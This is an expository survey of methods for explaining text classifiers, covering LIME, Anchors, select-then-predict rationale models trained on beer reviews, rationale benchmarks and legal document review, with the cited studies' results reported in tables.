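LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original text. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply that a word's "or" weight is always 1 minus its "and" weight. Both are close to 0.5 only if the bandwidth is large, so that distant copies count as much as near ones. At the default bandwidth, and for a long text, the formulas give about 0.63 for "and" and 0.37 for "or". The weights differ because near copies count for more, and removing one of the two words makes "and" false but leaves "or" true. This difference is of little use to a reader, because a plain highlight does not show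 it and two words with weights of 0.37 each could equally belong to a classifier that adds up modest contributions.

Mardaoui and Garreau judge LIME favourably overall. If a classifier only checks for one word, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and the others 0. If the classifier is linear, each LIME weight is roughly proportional to the word's true contribution. They also tried a small decision tree that returns 1 if a text contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave all three words high weights, with the highest for "food", and gave the other words almost none. These are the right words, but a reader could not reconstruct the rule from three highlighted words.

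### The same post, different words

Because LIME deletes words at random, running it twice on the same post can give two different explanations. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran it 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. For one post about cryptography, it chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For posts from the Christianity and atheism groups, different runs chose different sets of six words, and many of the frequent choices were uninformative. The classifier, a naive Bayes model with 91% accuracy, scores texts much as the toy spam filter does, so this can happen even with a simple classifier. LIME probably picks the same words every time when a few have large weights, but when many words have small, similar weights, its picks depend on the random deletions.

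Zhang and colleagues also count the uninformative words as a kind of uncertainty in LIME. This seems unfair to LIME, since a classifier may really rely on such words, as the header example shows. The variation between runs is a clearer fault.

Larger samples reduce this instability. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, explained three BERT-family classifiers using between 1,000 and 7,000 copies per text and compared the results with those from the default 5,000. On film reviews, the explanations were on average only 71.5% similar to the default ones. On two other collections, with shorter texts, the similarity was 82% and 84%. The explanations became more stable as the number of copies grew, and on film reviews they varied most below 4,000 copies. Burger and colleagues add that an earlier study greatly overstated the instability by using only 500 copies.

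Using more copies cannot remove the effect of the settings. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counts against the predicted class at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and for it above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. A user who keeps the default would see a stable answer, but its sign would depend on the value someone else chose.

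Ribeiro and colleagues suggested telling users how well the linear model fits. A test in the tutorial for *TextExplainer*, a version of LIME in the open-source Python library eli5, shows how this can help. An artificial classifier put a post in the medical class if it contained "medication" or had an odd number of characters. LIME found "medication" but missed the rule about length. The linear model's poor fit was visible in its weighted accuracy, which was 79%, compared with 99% when LIME explained an ordinary classifier.

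In another test, the classifier used fragments of four or five characters instead of words. The fit (92%) and the highlighted words both looked decent, but direct inspection showed that the classifier worked differently. Deleting whole words never produces the copies that would reveal the mistake. A good fit score can therefore mean that the copies were too much alike, and the user can't tell this from the score.

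### Rules instead of weights

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Anchors* (2018) addresses a different weakness of their own method, LIME. Readers don't know when its explanation of one text applies to another. For example, LIME might give "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", but a reader who assumed "not" was also positive in a review containing "not good" would be wrong.

Their new method, also called Anchors, returns a rule: if these words are in the text, the classifier will almost always give the same class, whatever the other words are. For the film sentence, the rule is "not" and "bad". More exactly, a set of words A from the text x is an anchor if

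P(f(z) = f(x)) ≥ τ, for random variations z of x that keep all the words in A.

The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and the threshold τ is 0.95. A rule's coverage is the share of variations to which it applies. (SP-LIME's coverage is a different quantity.)

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It estimates precision by running the classifier on random variations, and it uses most of these runs on candidates that are hard to tell apart. Because precision is estimated, the search accepts a rule only when there is 95% confidence that its true precision reaches the threshold τ. It returns the accepted rule with the highest coverage.

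Anchors distinguishes an "and" classifier from an "or" classifier. The rule must contain both words for "and" but only one for "or", because either word is enough. Anchors is in a sense the reverse of SEDC, which could get the toy spam message classified as not spam by deleting any one of "click", "free" and "winner". The anchor for that message consists of all three words, because no two of them guarantee a spam classification once the other words can vary.

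In the user study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course tried to predict what a classifier would do with new cases. They could answer "I don't know". None of the tasks was text classification. Two used tables of personal data, to predict income and reoffending, and two used a system that answers questions about a picture. These are the results after one explanation:

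| Task | Correct when they answered (LIME / Anchors) | Cases they answered (LIME / Anchors) | Seconds per case (LIME / Anchors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% / 100.0% | 89.2% / 43.1% | 28.5 / 13.0 |
| Reoffending | 98.1% / 97.8% | 55.4% / 24.6% | 24.6 / 14.4 |
| First picture | 57.5% / 93.0% | 71.5% / 31.9% | 8.6 / 5.4 |
| Second picture | 76.3% / 98.9% | 54.2% / 27.3% | 11.1 / 3.7 |

With anchors, students were faster and seldom wrong, but they answered about half as often as with LIME. On the income task, the LIME group got roughly 61% of all cases right and 28% wrong, while the Anchors group got 43% right and none wrong. Which is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. Anchors also weren't always more precise. They had no advantage in precision on the reoffending task after one explanation, and after two explanations LIME was slightly more precise on income (89.9% to 87.4%)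 but much less precise on reoffending (72.9% to 95.8%).

A precision of 95% is measured on random variations of one text, not on future texts. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) shows how much this matters, using a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words. But if the review contains "very" five times, Anchors usually returns only "good".

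In the official software, each word outside the rule has a 50% chance of disappearing from a variation. All five occurrences of "very" disappear in 1 case out of 32, or 3%, so "good" alone has a precision of 97% and passes. With four occurrences, this happens in 1 case out of 16, or 6%, and the rule fails. The classifier's prediction depends on "very" just as much in both reviews. Someone who applied the shorter rule to a new review that said only "good" would get the wrong answer.

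Lopardo and colleagues found that the software also differs from the method described in the 2018 paper. The paper replaces missing words with similar ones so that the sentences stay coherent, while the software by default replaces them with the token "UNK", which produces gibberish. When the classifier is very confident, many rules pass the test and the software in effect picks one at random. For a linear classifier of film reviews, the overlap between the anchor and an equally long list of the highest-weighted words was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.59 for reviews on which the classifier was less sure.

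### LIME and language models

LIME has stayed in use longer than the classifiers of 2016. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) still describes it as popular despite its instability. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys its many variants, sorting them by what they change and which problem they address. Many recent variants deal with problems that arise when the classifier is a large language model.

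LIME may run a classifier five thousand times to explain a single prediction. This takes seconds with a random forest but a great deal of computation with a large language model. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) avoids the repeated runs with a method that is trained once and can then explain any new sentence without deleting words. On four tasks, including the detection of fake news and of signs of depression, its results agreed more than 92% with those of LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides a prediction among the words by a rule from game theory. Agreement with LIME is a modest standard, because LIME's own explanations can vary from run to run. More importantly, removing the words that PLEX chose lowered the classifier's accuracy about as much as removing those that LIME and SHAP chose.

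Another problem is that outsiders can see only the output of commercial models. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) takes an answer from a closed model and uses a smaller open model to identify which words of the input support it. This greatly reduces calls to the closed model, but the word weights come from the smaller model's probabilities, and the two models may reach the same answer from different words.

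Deleting words also works poorly for language models. Broken grammar doesn't affect a bag-of-words classifier, but a language model processes the whole sentence, so the broken grammar itself may change the output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore applies LIME to whole sentences when explaining generated text, which keeps the grammar intact but can't show the effect of a single word. *LIME-LLM* (2026) still works word by word, but has a language model fill each gap with fluent text. It reports more stable and more plausible explanations than random deletion. The weights then depend partly on what the second model writes into the gaps. For example, replacing "dull" with "slow" and replacing it with "gripping" would give very different estimates of how much "dull" mattered.

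## Beer reviews: a classifier that may read only the words it selects

LIME and Anchors explain a classifier that has read the whole text, so they can credit words the classifier did not use. A select-then-predict model is meant to rule this out. Its selector picks a few words from the text, and its predictor classifies the text from those words alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design for neural networks.

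Barzilay and Jaakkola also worked on the MIT system Knight described, which marks snippets of pathology reports. Lei and colleagues name medicine as a field where people need to check what a prediction is based on, because the prediction may decide a patient's treatment. They tested their model on beer reviews, where it is easier to say which words a rationale should contain.

### A selector and a predictor

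The model predicts how many stars a reviewer gave a beer for its appearance, smell or palate (how it feels in the mouth). It works in three steps:

1. The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of being selected.
2. It draws a selection at random according to these probabilities.
3. The predictor receives only the selected words and predicts the rating.

Nobody marks the right words for training. The two parts learn together from the ratings, by lowering a single cost:

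cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (number of selected words) + λ₂ · (number of breaks)

A break occurs wherever a selected word is next to an unselected one, so the last term favours phrases over scattered words. Ratings run from 0 to 1. Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

In the paper's opening example, the rationale for a five-star appearance is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". With λ₁ at 0.0003, the penalty for this phrase is 6 × 0.0003 for its words plus 2 × 0.0006 for the breaks at its ends, or 0.0030 in total. Six scattered words would have 12 breaks and a penalty of 0.0090. An error of half a star adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the loss, so training should favor scattered words only if they improve the prediction noticeably.

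### Learning from sampled selections

Training a neural network means changing its weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. This doesn't work directly for a selector, because a slight change in its weights usually leaves the selection unchanged. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) explains that the gradient of such a discrete choice is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the choice changes.

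The average cost over all possible selections does change smoothly with the selector's probabilities. But a review of 145 words, the average length, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections. Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from a few random selections, using the identity

gradient of the average cost = average of (cost × gradient of log p(z)),

where p(z) is the probability that the selector draws selection z.

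Suppose only one word's selection is uncertain, and the selector passes that word on with probability p = 0.5. The loss is 0.01 with the word and 0.03 without it. The average loss, 0.01p + 0.03(1 − p), changes by −0.02 for each unit of p, so raising p lowers the loss. A sample that includes the word gives 0.01 × 1/p = 0.02 as an estimate of this rate of change, and a sample that leaves it out gives 0.03 × −1/(1 − p) = −0.06. The estimates average to the correct value, −0.02, but half of them have the wrong sign. When the selection of many words is uncertain, training can be slow and unstable.

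Wu describes two other workarounds. One keeps the hard choice but replaces its missing gradient with a made-up one, for example by computing the gradient as if the selector had passed on its scores unchanged. The other replaces the hard choice with fractional weights. This provides a gradient, but the predictor may receive a little of every word, so it is no longer clear which words it used.

### The test on 994 reviews

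The dataset has 1.58 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. People who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell too, and the correlation between the ratings for two aspects averages 63.5%. A model trained on all the reviews could therefore predict the smell rating from remarks about taste. To reduce this problem, Lei and colleagues trained on a subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect, in which the ratings were less correlated. They left out taste because its ratings remained too strongly correlated with the overall score.

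For 994 other reviews, people had labelled each sentence with the aspects it discusses. Precision is the percentage of selected words that come from a sentence about the right aspect:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-weighted words of a linear classifier | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention model | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector that chooses each word separately | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
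| Selector whose choices depend on earlier ones | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

Each method selected about 13% of the words for appearance (14% for the last selector) and 7% for smell and palate. The attention model learns a weight for every word, and researchers dispute whether such weights explain its predictions.

These are good results for a model trained without any marked rationales. However, any word in the right sentence counts as correct, including "the" or the full stop. High precision therefore shows that the selector picked words from sentences on the right topic, but not that it chose the words that express an opinion, or that the predictor used them sensibly.

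### A comma for bad beer and a full stop for good

The selector reads the whole review and can encode the answer in its choice of words. Words outside the rationale can therefore influence the prediction, although researchers generally accept these rationales as faithful because the predictor provably receives only the selected words.

Suppose a review reads "Looks like swamp water, no head." The selector classifies it as negative and passes on only the comma. When it classifies a review as positive, it passes on only a full stop. The predictor learns that a comma means negative and a full stop means positive, so its answers are as accurate as the selector's hidden classifications. The answer for this review depends on "swamp water", even though the predictor receives only the comma.

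The training penalty even encourages this. One comma in mid-sentence adds a penalty of 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015, half that of the six-word phrase that describes the ruby colour. The comma would also pass a sufficiency test, since the predictor gives the same answer from the comma alone. A comprehensiveness test could expose the code if the tester deleted the highlighted comma and ran the selector again. In a review with several commas, the prediction would not change, because the selector would pass on another comma.

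In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this failure degeneration. The selector could also signal the class by position, passing on the first word for one class and the last word for the other. The danger is greatest when the selector has already predicted the class before it chooses words. The researchers built such a selector, which first classifies the full text and then picks words for the predicted class. From a review that calls a beer "really cloudy" and "pretty gross, actually, like swamp water", it chose a full stop with the word "looks", and the word "no" twice.

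It is harder to establish how often trained models use a code. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For Lei and colleagues' design, it was correct 69.1% of the time on film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41.4% of the time on news stories with four topics (chance is 25%). The length of the selections and their counts of punctuation marks and capital letters were also more informative than the same measures for the full texts.

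Jacovi and Goldberg say that this does not prove the predictors used such signals. Part of the result could also arise because real evidence for one class tends to come later in a text or take more words, but the design does not prevent the use of such signals.

The selector can also base a hidden decision on one word and pass on another that looks like a good reason. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned that "Iran" goes with bad reviews, but its training also rewards it for imitating human rationales, and people would avoid giving that reason. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" and passes on "disappointed". Since it passes on this word only when it has classified a review as negative, the predictor learns to treat the word as a sure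 sign of a bad review. The highlight suggests that the classifier merely misread "disappointed", but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the decision.

### Testing the words left out

If the selector passes only a comma to the predictor, the real evidence remains in the rest of the review. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third network, the complement predictor, which is trained to predict the class from the words that the selector left out. The selector must now help the predictor while keeping the complement predictor's loss above the predictor's by a set margin. Selecting only a comma no longer works, because the complement predictor could still predict the class from "swamp water".

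They tested this on sentences about the appearance of beers, with positive and negative as the classes. The selections averaged about eight words. An accuracy of around 50% on the left-out words would mean that the selection had captured all the evidence:

| Model | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the words left out |
|---|---|---|
| All words selected | 87.1% | 51.3% |
| Random words selected | 74.3% | 83.1% |
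| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same with a complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector that classifies first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same with a complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

With the selector that classifies first, the predictor matched the accuracy of a full-text classifier. But this selector left more evidence in the unselected words than a random choice did, so its selections must have conveyed the class mostly by means other than the evidence they contained. Adding the complement predictor largely corrected this but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. It made little difference to Lei and colleagues' original design, probably because there was less of this signalling to correct.

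Even the lowest accuracy from the left-out words, 73.2%, is far above chance. People also found evidence in these words, guessing the class correctly from them alone 63.5% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 58.0% of the time for the selector that classifies first with a complement predictor.

Yu and colleagues prove that a selection minimizes the training loss if it is sufficient and compact and leaves too little evidence in the other words to predict the label. But training may not find such a selection. The remedy also checks only where the evidence is, not which words the predictor relies on. A selector could pass on "swamp water" along with a comma, and the predictor could still rely on the comma.

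### Two parts that hold each other back

Even without a code, the selector and predictor can get stuck because each adapts to the other and neither can improve by changing alone. At the start of training, the selector's choices are nearly random. Suppose it mostly passes on the opening words of each review, which reveal little. The predictor learns to use them and is right 60% of the time. When the selector passes on "gross" instead, the predictor does no better than chance, because it has rarely received that word. The error goes up, and the selector returns to the opening words.

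*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) lists this problem, known as interlocking, among six common faults of select-then-predict models. Interlocking does not always last. In Lei and colleagues' runs for smell, precision started low but became high after a few passes through the data.

A2R, a method from 2021, adds a second predictor that receives the words with fractional weights instead of a hard selection, so it can still use the rest of the text when an early selection is bad. In Brinner and Zarrieß's tests, A2R classified film reviews almost as well as an ordinary classifier, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.955 compared with 0.965. On abstracts from invasion biology, A2R scored 0.654, while the ordinary classifier scored 0.776.

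Separate training avoids interlocking. In FRESH, which Jain and colleagues proposed in 2020, an ordinary classifier first learns from full texts. A saliency method then scores each word's importance to that classifier and picks the words to keep. A new predictor learns from these words alone. The selector never adapts to the predictor, so training cannot produce a code between them.

The selection can still reveal the answer, because it comes from a classifier that has learned the same task. When Jacovi and Goldberg repeated their test on FRESH, the positions of the selected words were enough to predict the decision 54.2% of the time on film reviews, down from 69.1%, which is a large improvement. On news stories the figure was 35.4%, still well above the 25% expected by chance.

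Both designs are also less accurate than a similar classifier that reads full texts. Lei and colleagues' design made 22% more errors on film reviews and 33% more on news stories, while FRESH made 15% and 50% more. Jacovi and Goldberg took some of these figures from earlier papers that used different networks, so the figures don't show which design is better.

### Spurious cues in the data

A selector can also pick words that the classifier does use but that describe the wrong aspect of the beer. In the full set of beer reviews, words about taste help predict the smell rating, and the training loss doesn't penalize them more than words about smell. Lei and colleagues built their less correlated subsets by using a simple regression to predict each aspect's rating from the other ratings and keeping the reviews it predicted worst. This discarded about 95% of the reviews and required knowing about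 the problem in advance.

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang et al., 2020) changes the training goal instead. The same predictor, reading only the selected words, must be the best one in several environments, which are groups of data where the spurious cue behaves differently. For the beer reviews, one group might contain beers whose smell and taste ratings agree, and another might contain beers whose ratings differ. Words about taste would predict the smell rating well in the first group but not in the second, so the selector would have to drop them. This method still requires groups in which the cue varies, and people may not think to form them for a cue they don't suspect.

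*UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to suggest cues to look for. It gives the language model batches of training texts without their labels and prompts it for surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. The language model writes each pattern as a rule that a program can check on any text, so a person does not have to rely on the language model's description.

### Spurious cues that the selector creates

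Cleaning the data may not be enough. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a selector can create a spurious cue in data that had none. Suppose that every review contains a full stop and half of the reviews are positive, so the presence of a full stop doesn't help predict the class. Early in training, the selector happens to pass on a full stop from 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones. Among the selections that contain a full stop, 60% are now positive. The predictor learns to use this pattern, exaggerating it lowers the selector's loss, and the two end up using the full stop as a code for the class. This can happen without anyone designing the code and without the selector knowing the class beforehand.

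Their evidence includes a model trained on the beer reviews that selected only "." as its rationale for a positive review, though they admit they cherry-picked this example. In a broader experiment, they trained a selector only to keep its selections short and coherent, so it passed on an essentially random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on them, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58%, which suggests that the fragments contained little real evidence.

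This comparison probably overstates the effect. A network trained on full reviews may do badly on fragments even when they contain evidence. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the appearance of beers, a predictor trained on a random 10% of the words reached 65.7%. The 95% was on the training reviews, and the predictor did much worse on new ones, so it may have memorised many of the fragments.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues add a third network, the attacker, which selects words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a good beer, the attacker can easily select one from a negative review. It can rarely do the same with "delicious", because few negative reviews contain the word. The predictor then learns to answer 50–50 on whatever the attacker selects, so the code no longer works.

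Some negative reviews contain real praise, and the attacker may select it. The predictor is then trained on the same praise with a target of 1 when the selector takes it from positive reviews and 0.5 when the attacker takes it from negative ones. If praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, its average target is at least (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so the predictor should still treat praise as a positive sign.

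The attacker succeeded very often on the beer reviews without the remedy, but about 50% of the time with it. The rationales also overlapped more with those that people had marked. When the model selected about 10% of the text, the F1 score for this overlap rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for the appearance of beers, from 63.7 to 66.6 for smell and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. These gains come from a single random seed, so individual differences may be partly luck, but the scores rose in all 12 comparisons with the basic model on beer and hotel reviews.

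Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the rationales for the hotel reviews. The basic model classified 97.5% of the reviews of hotel service correctly, but its F1 score for overlap with the marked words was only 33.5. With the attacker, the overlap score rose to 47.1 and accuracy fell slightly to 97.0%. A stronger network did not solve the problem either. On the appearance of beers, the basic model's overlap score was 20.0 when it used the pretrained network BERT and 48.8 when it used a smaller recurrent network, though the BERT result comes from another team's experiments.

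### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the order of the steps is wrong. In their alternative, the predictor first classifies the full text. A selector then looks for a part of the text that supports this decision, and the predictor reads only that part to confirm that the answer stays the same. The predictor has already made the decision, so the selector cannot influence it, and no accuracy is lost. But the rationale is now only supporting evidence, and other words may have contributed just as much to the decision.

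Brinner and Zarrieß's RTP (rationalized transformer predictor) also classifies from the full text. A single network predicts the class and, in the same pass, gives every word a value between 0 and 1 for each class. To train these values, the method makes two altered copies of the text, one with the low-value words faded out and the other with the high-value words faded out. The network should recognise the class in the first copy but not in the second. Because words can be partly faded, training needs no random selections. The network learns to classify from unaltered texts only, so it cannot learn a code in which the choice of highlighted words signals the class.

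RTP builds on MaRC, a post-hoc method from *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, which Brinner and Zarrieß first published in 2023. MaRC searches for the best values separately for each text, which can require running the classifier hundreds of times.

These are the results on film reviews:

| Method | F1 score for classification | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
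|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 0.930 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| The same with a complement predictor | 0.955 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| Ordinary classifier explained by LIME | 0.965 | 0.005 | 0.603 |
| RTP | 0.975 | −0.029 | 0.851 |

The models that are supposedly faithful by design score much lower on comprehensiveness than LIME. This may be partly because a predictor trained on fragments learns to classify text with words missing, so deleting a few affects it less. Each score describes a different classifier, so the gap does not necessarily mean that LIME's lists are more faithful.

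RTP's lead also counts for somewhat less because its training rewards almost exactly what these two measures test. On the biology abstracts, it again had the highest comprehensiveness (0.697), but its sufficiency (0.088) was worse than that of the basic selector and predictor (−0.052). Brinner and Zarrieß attribute RTP's slightly better classification to chance variation between training runs.

RTP's classifier reads every word, so RTP also lacks the guarantee that made the beer-review model attractive, that only the selected words can affect the answer. Brinner and Zarrieß say that scores for individual words do not completely describe the network's reasoning, and that a complete description this simple is probably impossible.

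## Film reviews and legal documents: checking highlighted words against people and against the classifier

Researchers can test the plausibility of a highlight by comparing it with the words that people mark. Deleting the highlighted words and running the classifier again is meant to test the highlight's faithfulness. But deletion produces texts unlike any in the training data, so a change in the output can be hard to interpret.

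### Marking the reasons in film reviews

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had people highlight the evidence for each label they gave a text. They wanted to train a classifier on fewer texts, not to explain its decisions. The highlights cover 1,800 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, with about eight highlighted passages per review.

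The method makes a copy of each review without the marked phrases, and trains a linear classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. If the copy of a favourable review lacks only the word "gripping", the classifier can be more confident about the original only if it gives "gripping" positive points. DeYoung and colleagues later used the same kind of copy for their comprehensiveness test, but removed the machine's highlights instead of a person's.

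*Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) reports that this method classified 88.9% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary linear classifier. The paper's own neural network reached 90.4%, and a similar network trained without the marks reached 87.1%. The paper's network estimates how likely a person would be to mark each sentence as a reason for a positive or a negative label. It multiplies the numbers that represent the sentence by the larger of these two probabilities, adds up the results for all the sentences and uses the total to classify the review.

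Zhang and colleagues offer the sentences with the highest probabilities as the explanation, and say that by construction these influence the decision most. That seems too strong, because the decision depends on a total over every sentence, and thirty sentences with small weights can outweigh one with a large weight. Still, whole sentences keep context that single words lose. For a negative review of *The English Patient*, the network picked a sentence in which the reviewer calls the acting and the desert cinematography the film's "only redeeming qualities". A keyword list drawn from that sentence might have shown "redeeming", "fine" and "beautiful".

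### Lawyers' passages in 23,791 documents

In a lawsuit or an investigation, a company may have to hand over every document that a request covers. Lawyers call these documents responsive and often use a text classifier to find them. One relevant passage is enough to make a long document responsive, so a lawyer shown that passage could check the classifier's decision without reading the rest.

*Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) uses data from a finished case in which lawyers labelled 688,294 documents and marked a passage in each responsive one to justify the label. The researchers kept 23,791 responsive documents whose passages had 10 to 250 words and matched the document text exactly. The documents averaged 970 words, and the lawyers' passages about 52.

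Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, used the same collection to compare ways of finding these passages. They trained a linear bag-of-words classifier on the labels alone, cut each document into overlapping snippets and ranked the snippets by three scores:

- The **snippet score** is the probability that the classifier gives the snippet when it reads the snippet as if it were a whole document.
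- The **removal score** is the share of the document's score that disappears with the snippet. If d is the document, s the snippet and DS the classifier's score, it equals (DS(d) − DS(d without s)) / DS(d), or zero if the score rises.
- The **keyword score** adds up weight × frequency for the important words in the snippet and divides the sum by the total for the document. Only the 100 words with the highest weights counted, out of 20,000.

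The snippet score resembles a sufficiency test, and the removal score resembles a comprehensiveness test. A snippet counted as a hit if it overlapped with the lawyer's passage by more than half the length of the shorter of the two. For documents that the classifier had identified as responsive, these are the percentages in which at least one of the top-ranked snippets was a hit:

| Ranking | Top snippet, 50 words | Top five, 50 words | Top snippet, 200 words | Top five, 200 words |
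|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet score | 33.5% | 67.2% | 53.8% | 86.7% |
| Removal score | 33.2% | 62.7% | 54.2% | 84.6% |
| Keyword score | 16.3% | 54.4% | 33.5% | 81.6% |
| Weighted mix of all three | 34.0% | 67.5% | 54.4% | 86.6% |

The left-hand column is the most informative. An average document had 39 snippets of 50 words, and about two of them would overlap enough with a typical passage, so a random pick would succeed roughly 5% of the time. The better results in the right-hand column mean little, because five overlapping snippets of 200 words cover at least 600 words, which is most of an average document.

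Mahoney and colleagues suggest that the removal score does slightly worse because a document may contain several responsive passages. If the same fact appears in two places, deleting one of them barely changes the document's score. They attribute the keyword score's poor result to the short word list, which gave many snippets a score of zero.

The results also depend on what counts as a hit. Chhatwal and colleagues counted any overlap with the lawyer's passage, and the top 50-word snippet from their document classifier was a hit in 44% of the responsive documents. Mahoney and colleagues used a stricter rule and got 35% from the same kind of classifier on the same collection.

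Chhatwal and colleagues also trained a classifier on the marked passages themselves. It found slightly more passages than the document classifier with 50-word snippets (48% against 44%), but far fewer with 200-word snippets (45% against 60%). They think it handled irrelevant words badly because its training passages contained few of them. A classifier's score for a text therefore depends partly on how closely the text resembles those it was trained on. This dependence is also the main problem with deletion tests.

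Snippets can also expose a classifier's mistakes. Mahoney and colleagues trained a classifier to find e-mails about protecting manatees in the published correspondence of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. One e-mail chain scored 34.8 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50. But a snippet from it, about a speedboat race in manatee habitat, scored 87.0, and the rest of the chain scored only 2.9. The chain was relevant, but a long administrative discussion had lowered its overall score.

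### Seven datasets with marked reasons

By 2019, many researchers were producing rationales, but they used different data and measurements, so nobody could compare the results. DeYoung and colleagues put seven existing datasets with human rationales into a common format as the ERASER benchmark. Four contain the marked film reviews, articles on clinical trials, claims to check against source texts, and pairs of sentences in which one may follow from the other. The other three contain questions about Wikipedia passages, short texts or common sense. Average text lengths range from 16 words or word pieces for the sentence pairs to 4,761 for the trial articles.

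ERASER measures agreement with people in several ways, because requiring an exact match would be too harsh. One measure divides the number of words that both the person and the machine marked by the number that at least one of them marked, and counts a score above 0.5 as a match. Suppose a person marks eight words, and the machine marks five of those and one other. The score is 5/9, or 0.56, which is a match. A stricter count by words gives a precision of 5/6, a recall of 5/8 and an F1 score of 0.71.

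People do not fully agree with each other, so a machine should not be expected to score 1. On the film reviews, the F1 score between individual annotators and the majority was 0.80. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across the six datasets for which DeYoung and colleagues report it.

People may also stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify a label. A machine that highlights other good evidence then loses points for it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all the evidence in some of the test texts, including at least 200 film reviews.

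Even if people marked all the evidence in a text and the highlighted words matched their marks perfectly, the highlights might not be faithful to the classifier, because the people who made the marks never looked at it. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. A classifier built on BERT gave a review of a 1940 film a 100% probability of being positive. The researchers then changed several names and the year, and shortened "It is" to "It's". The classifier now labelled the review negative with 80% probability, although the review still called the film "very enjoyable" and the evidence that people had marked was the same. Highlighting that evidence would have matched people's marks in both versions without showing that names or dates could reverse the decision.

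Scoring an explanation by how well it agrees with the words people marked can also penalise an accurate explanation. Nobody would have marked the header word "Posting" in the newsgroup posts, so LIME's most useful finding there would have counted as an error.

### Bigger highlights and bigger drops

Deletion tests avoid this problem by running the classifier, but their scores depend on how much text the highlight covers. Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review*, had documents from three more cases without any marked passages, so they judged highlights only by the drop in the classifier's score. They trained new classifiers on snippets that the document classifier had scored highly, and compared the highlights:

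| Case | Drop, document classifier | Words removed | Drop, snippet classifier | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 94 | 0.70 | 190 |
| B | 0.31 | 67 | 0.31 | 97 |
| C | 0.34 | 113 | 0.52 | 218 |

The snippet classifier seems better in two cases and equal in the third, but it removed more words and had a smaller drop per word in all three. The smaller drop per word does not show that the document classifier was better, because the documents differed somewhat between the methods and a second hundred words will usually matter less than the first. Mahoney and colleagues acknowledge that the larger drops came partly from removing more text. For methods that rank words, ERASER reduces this problem by comparing extracts of the same lengths.

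### A question reduced to "did"

The more serious objection is that a text with words missing is unlike anything in the classifier's training set. If the probability drops, the missing words may have been important, or the remaining text may just be strange.

Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that neural networks can behave strangely on such texts. They repeatedly removed the word that seemed least important to the network, as long as its answer stayed the same. They gave one network a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When they had cut the question to the single word "did", the network still gave the same answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. They found similar behaviour in classifiers of sentence pairs.

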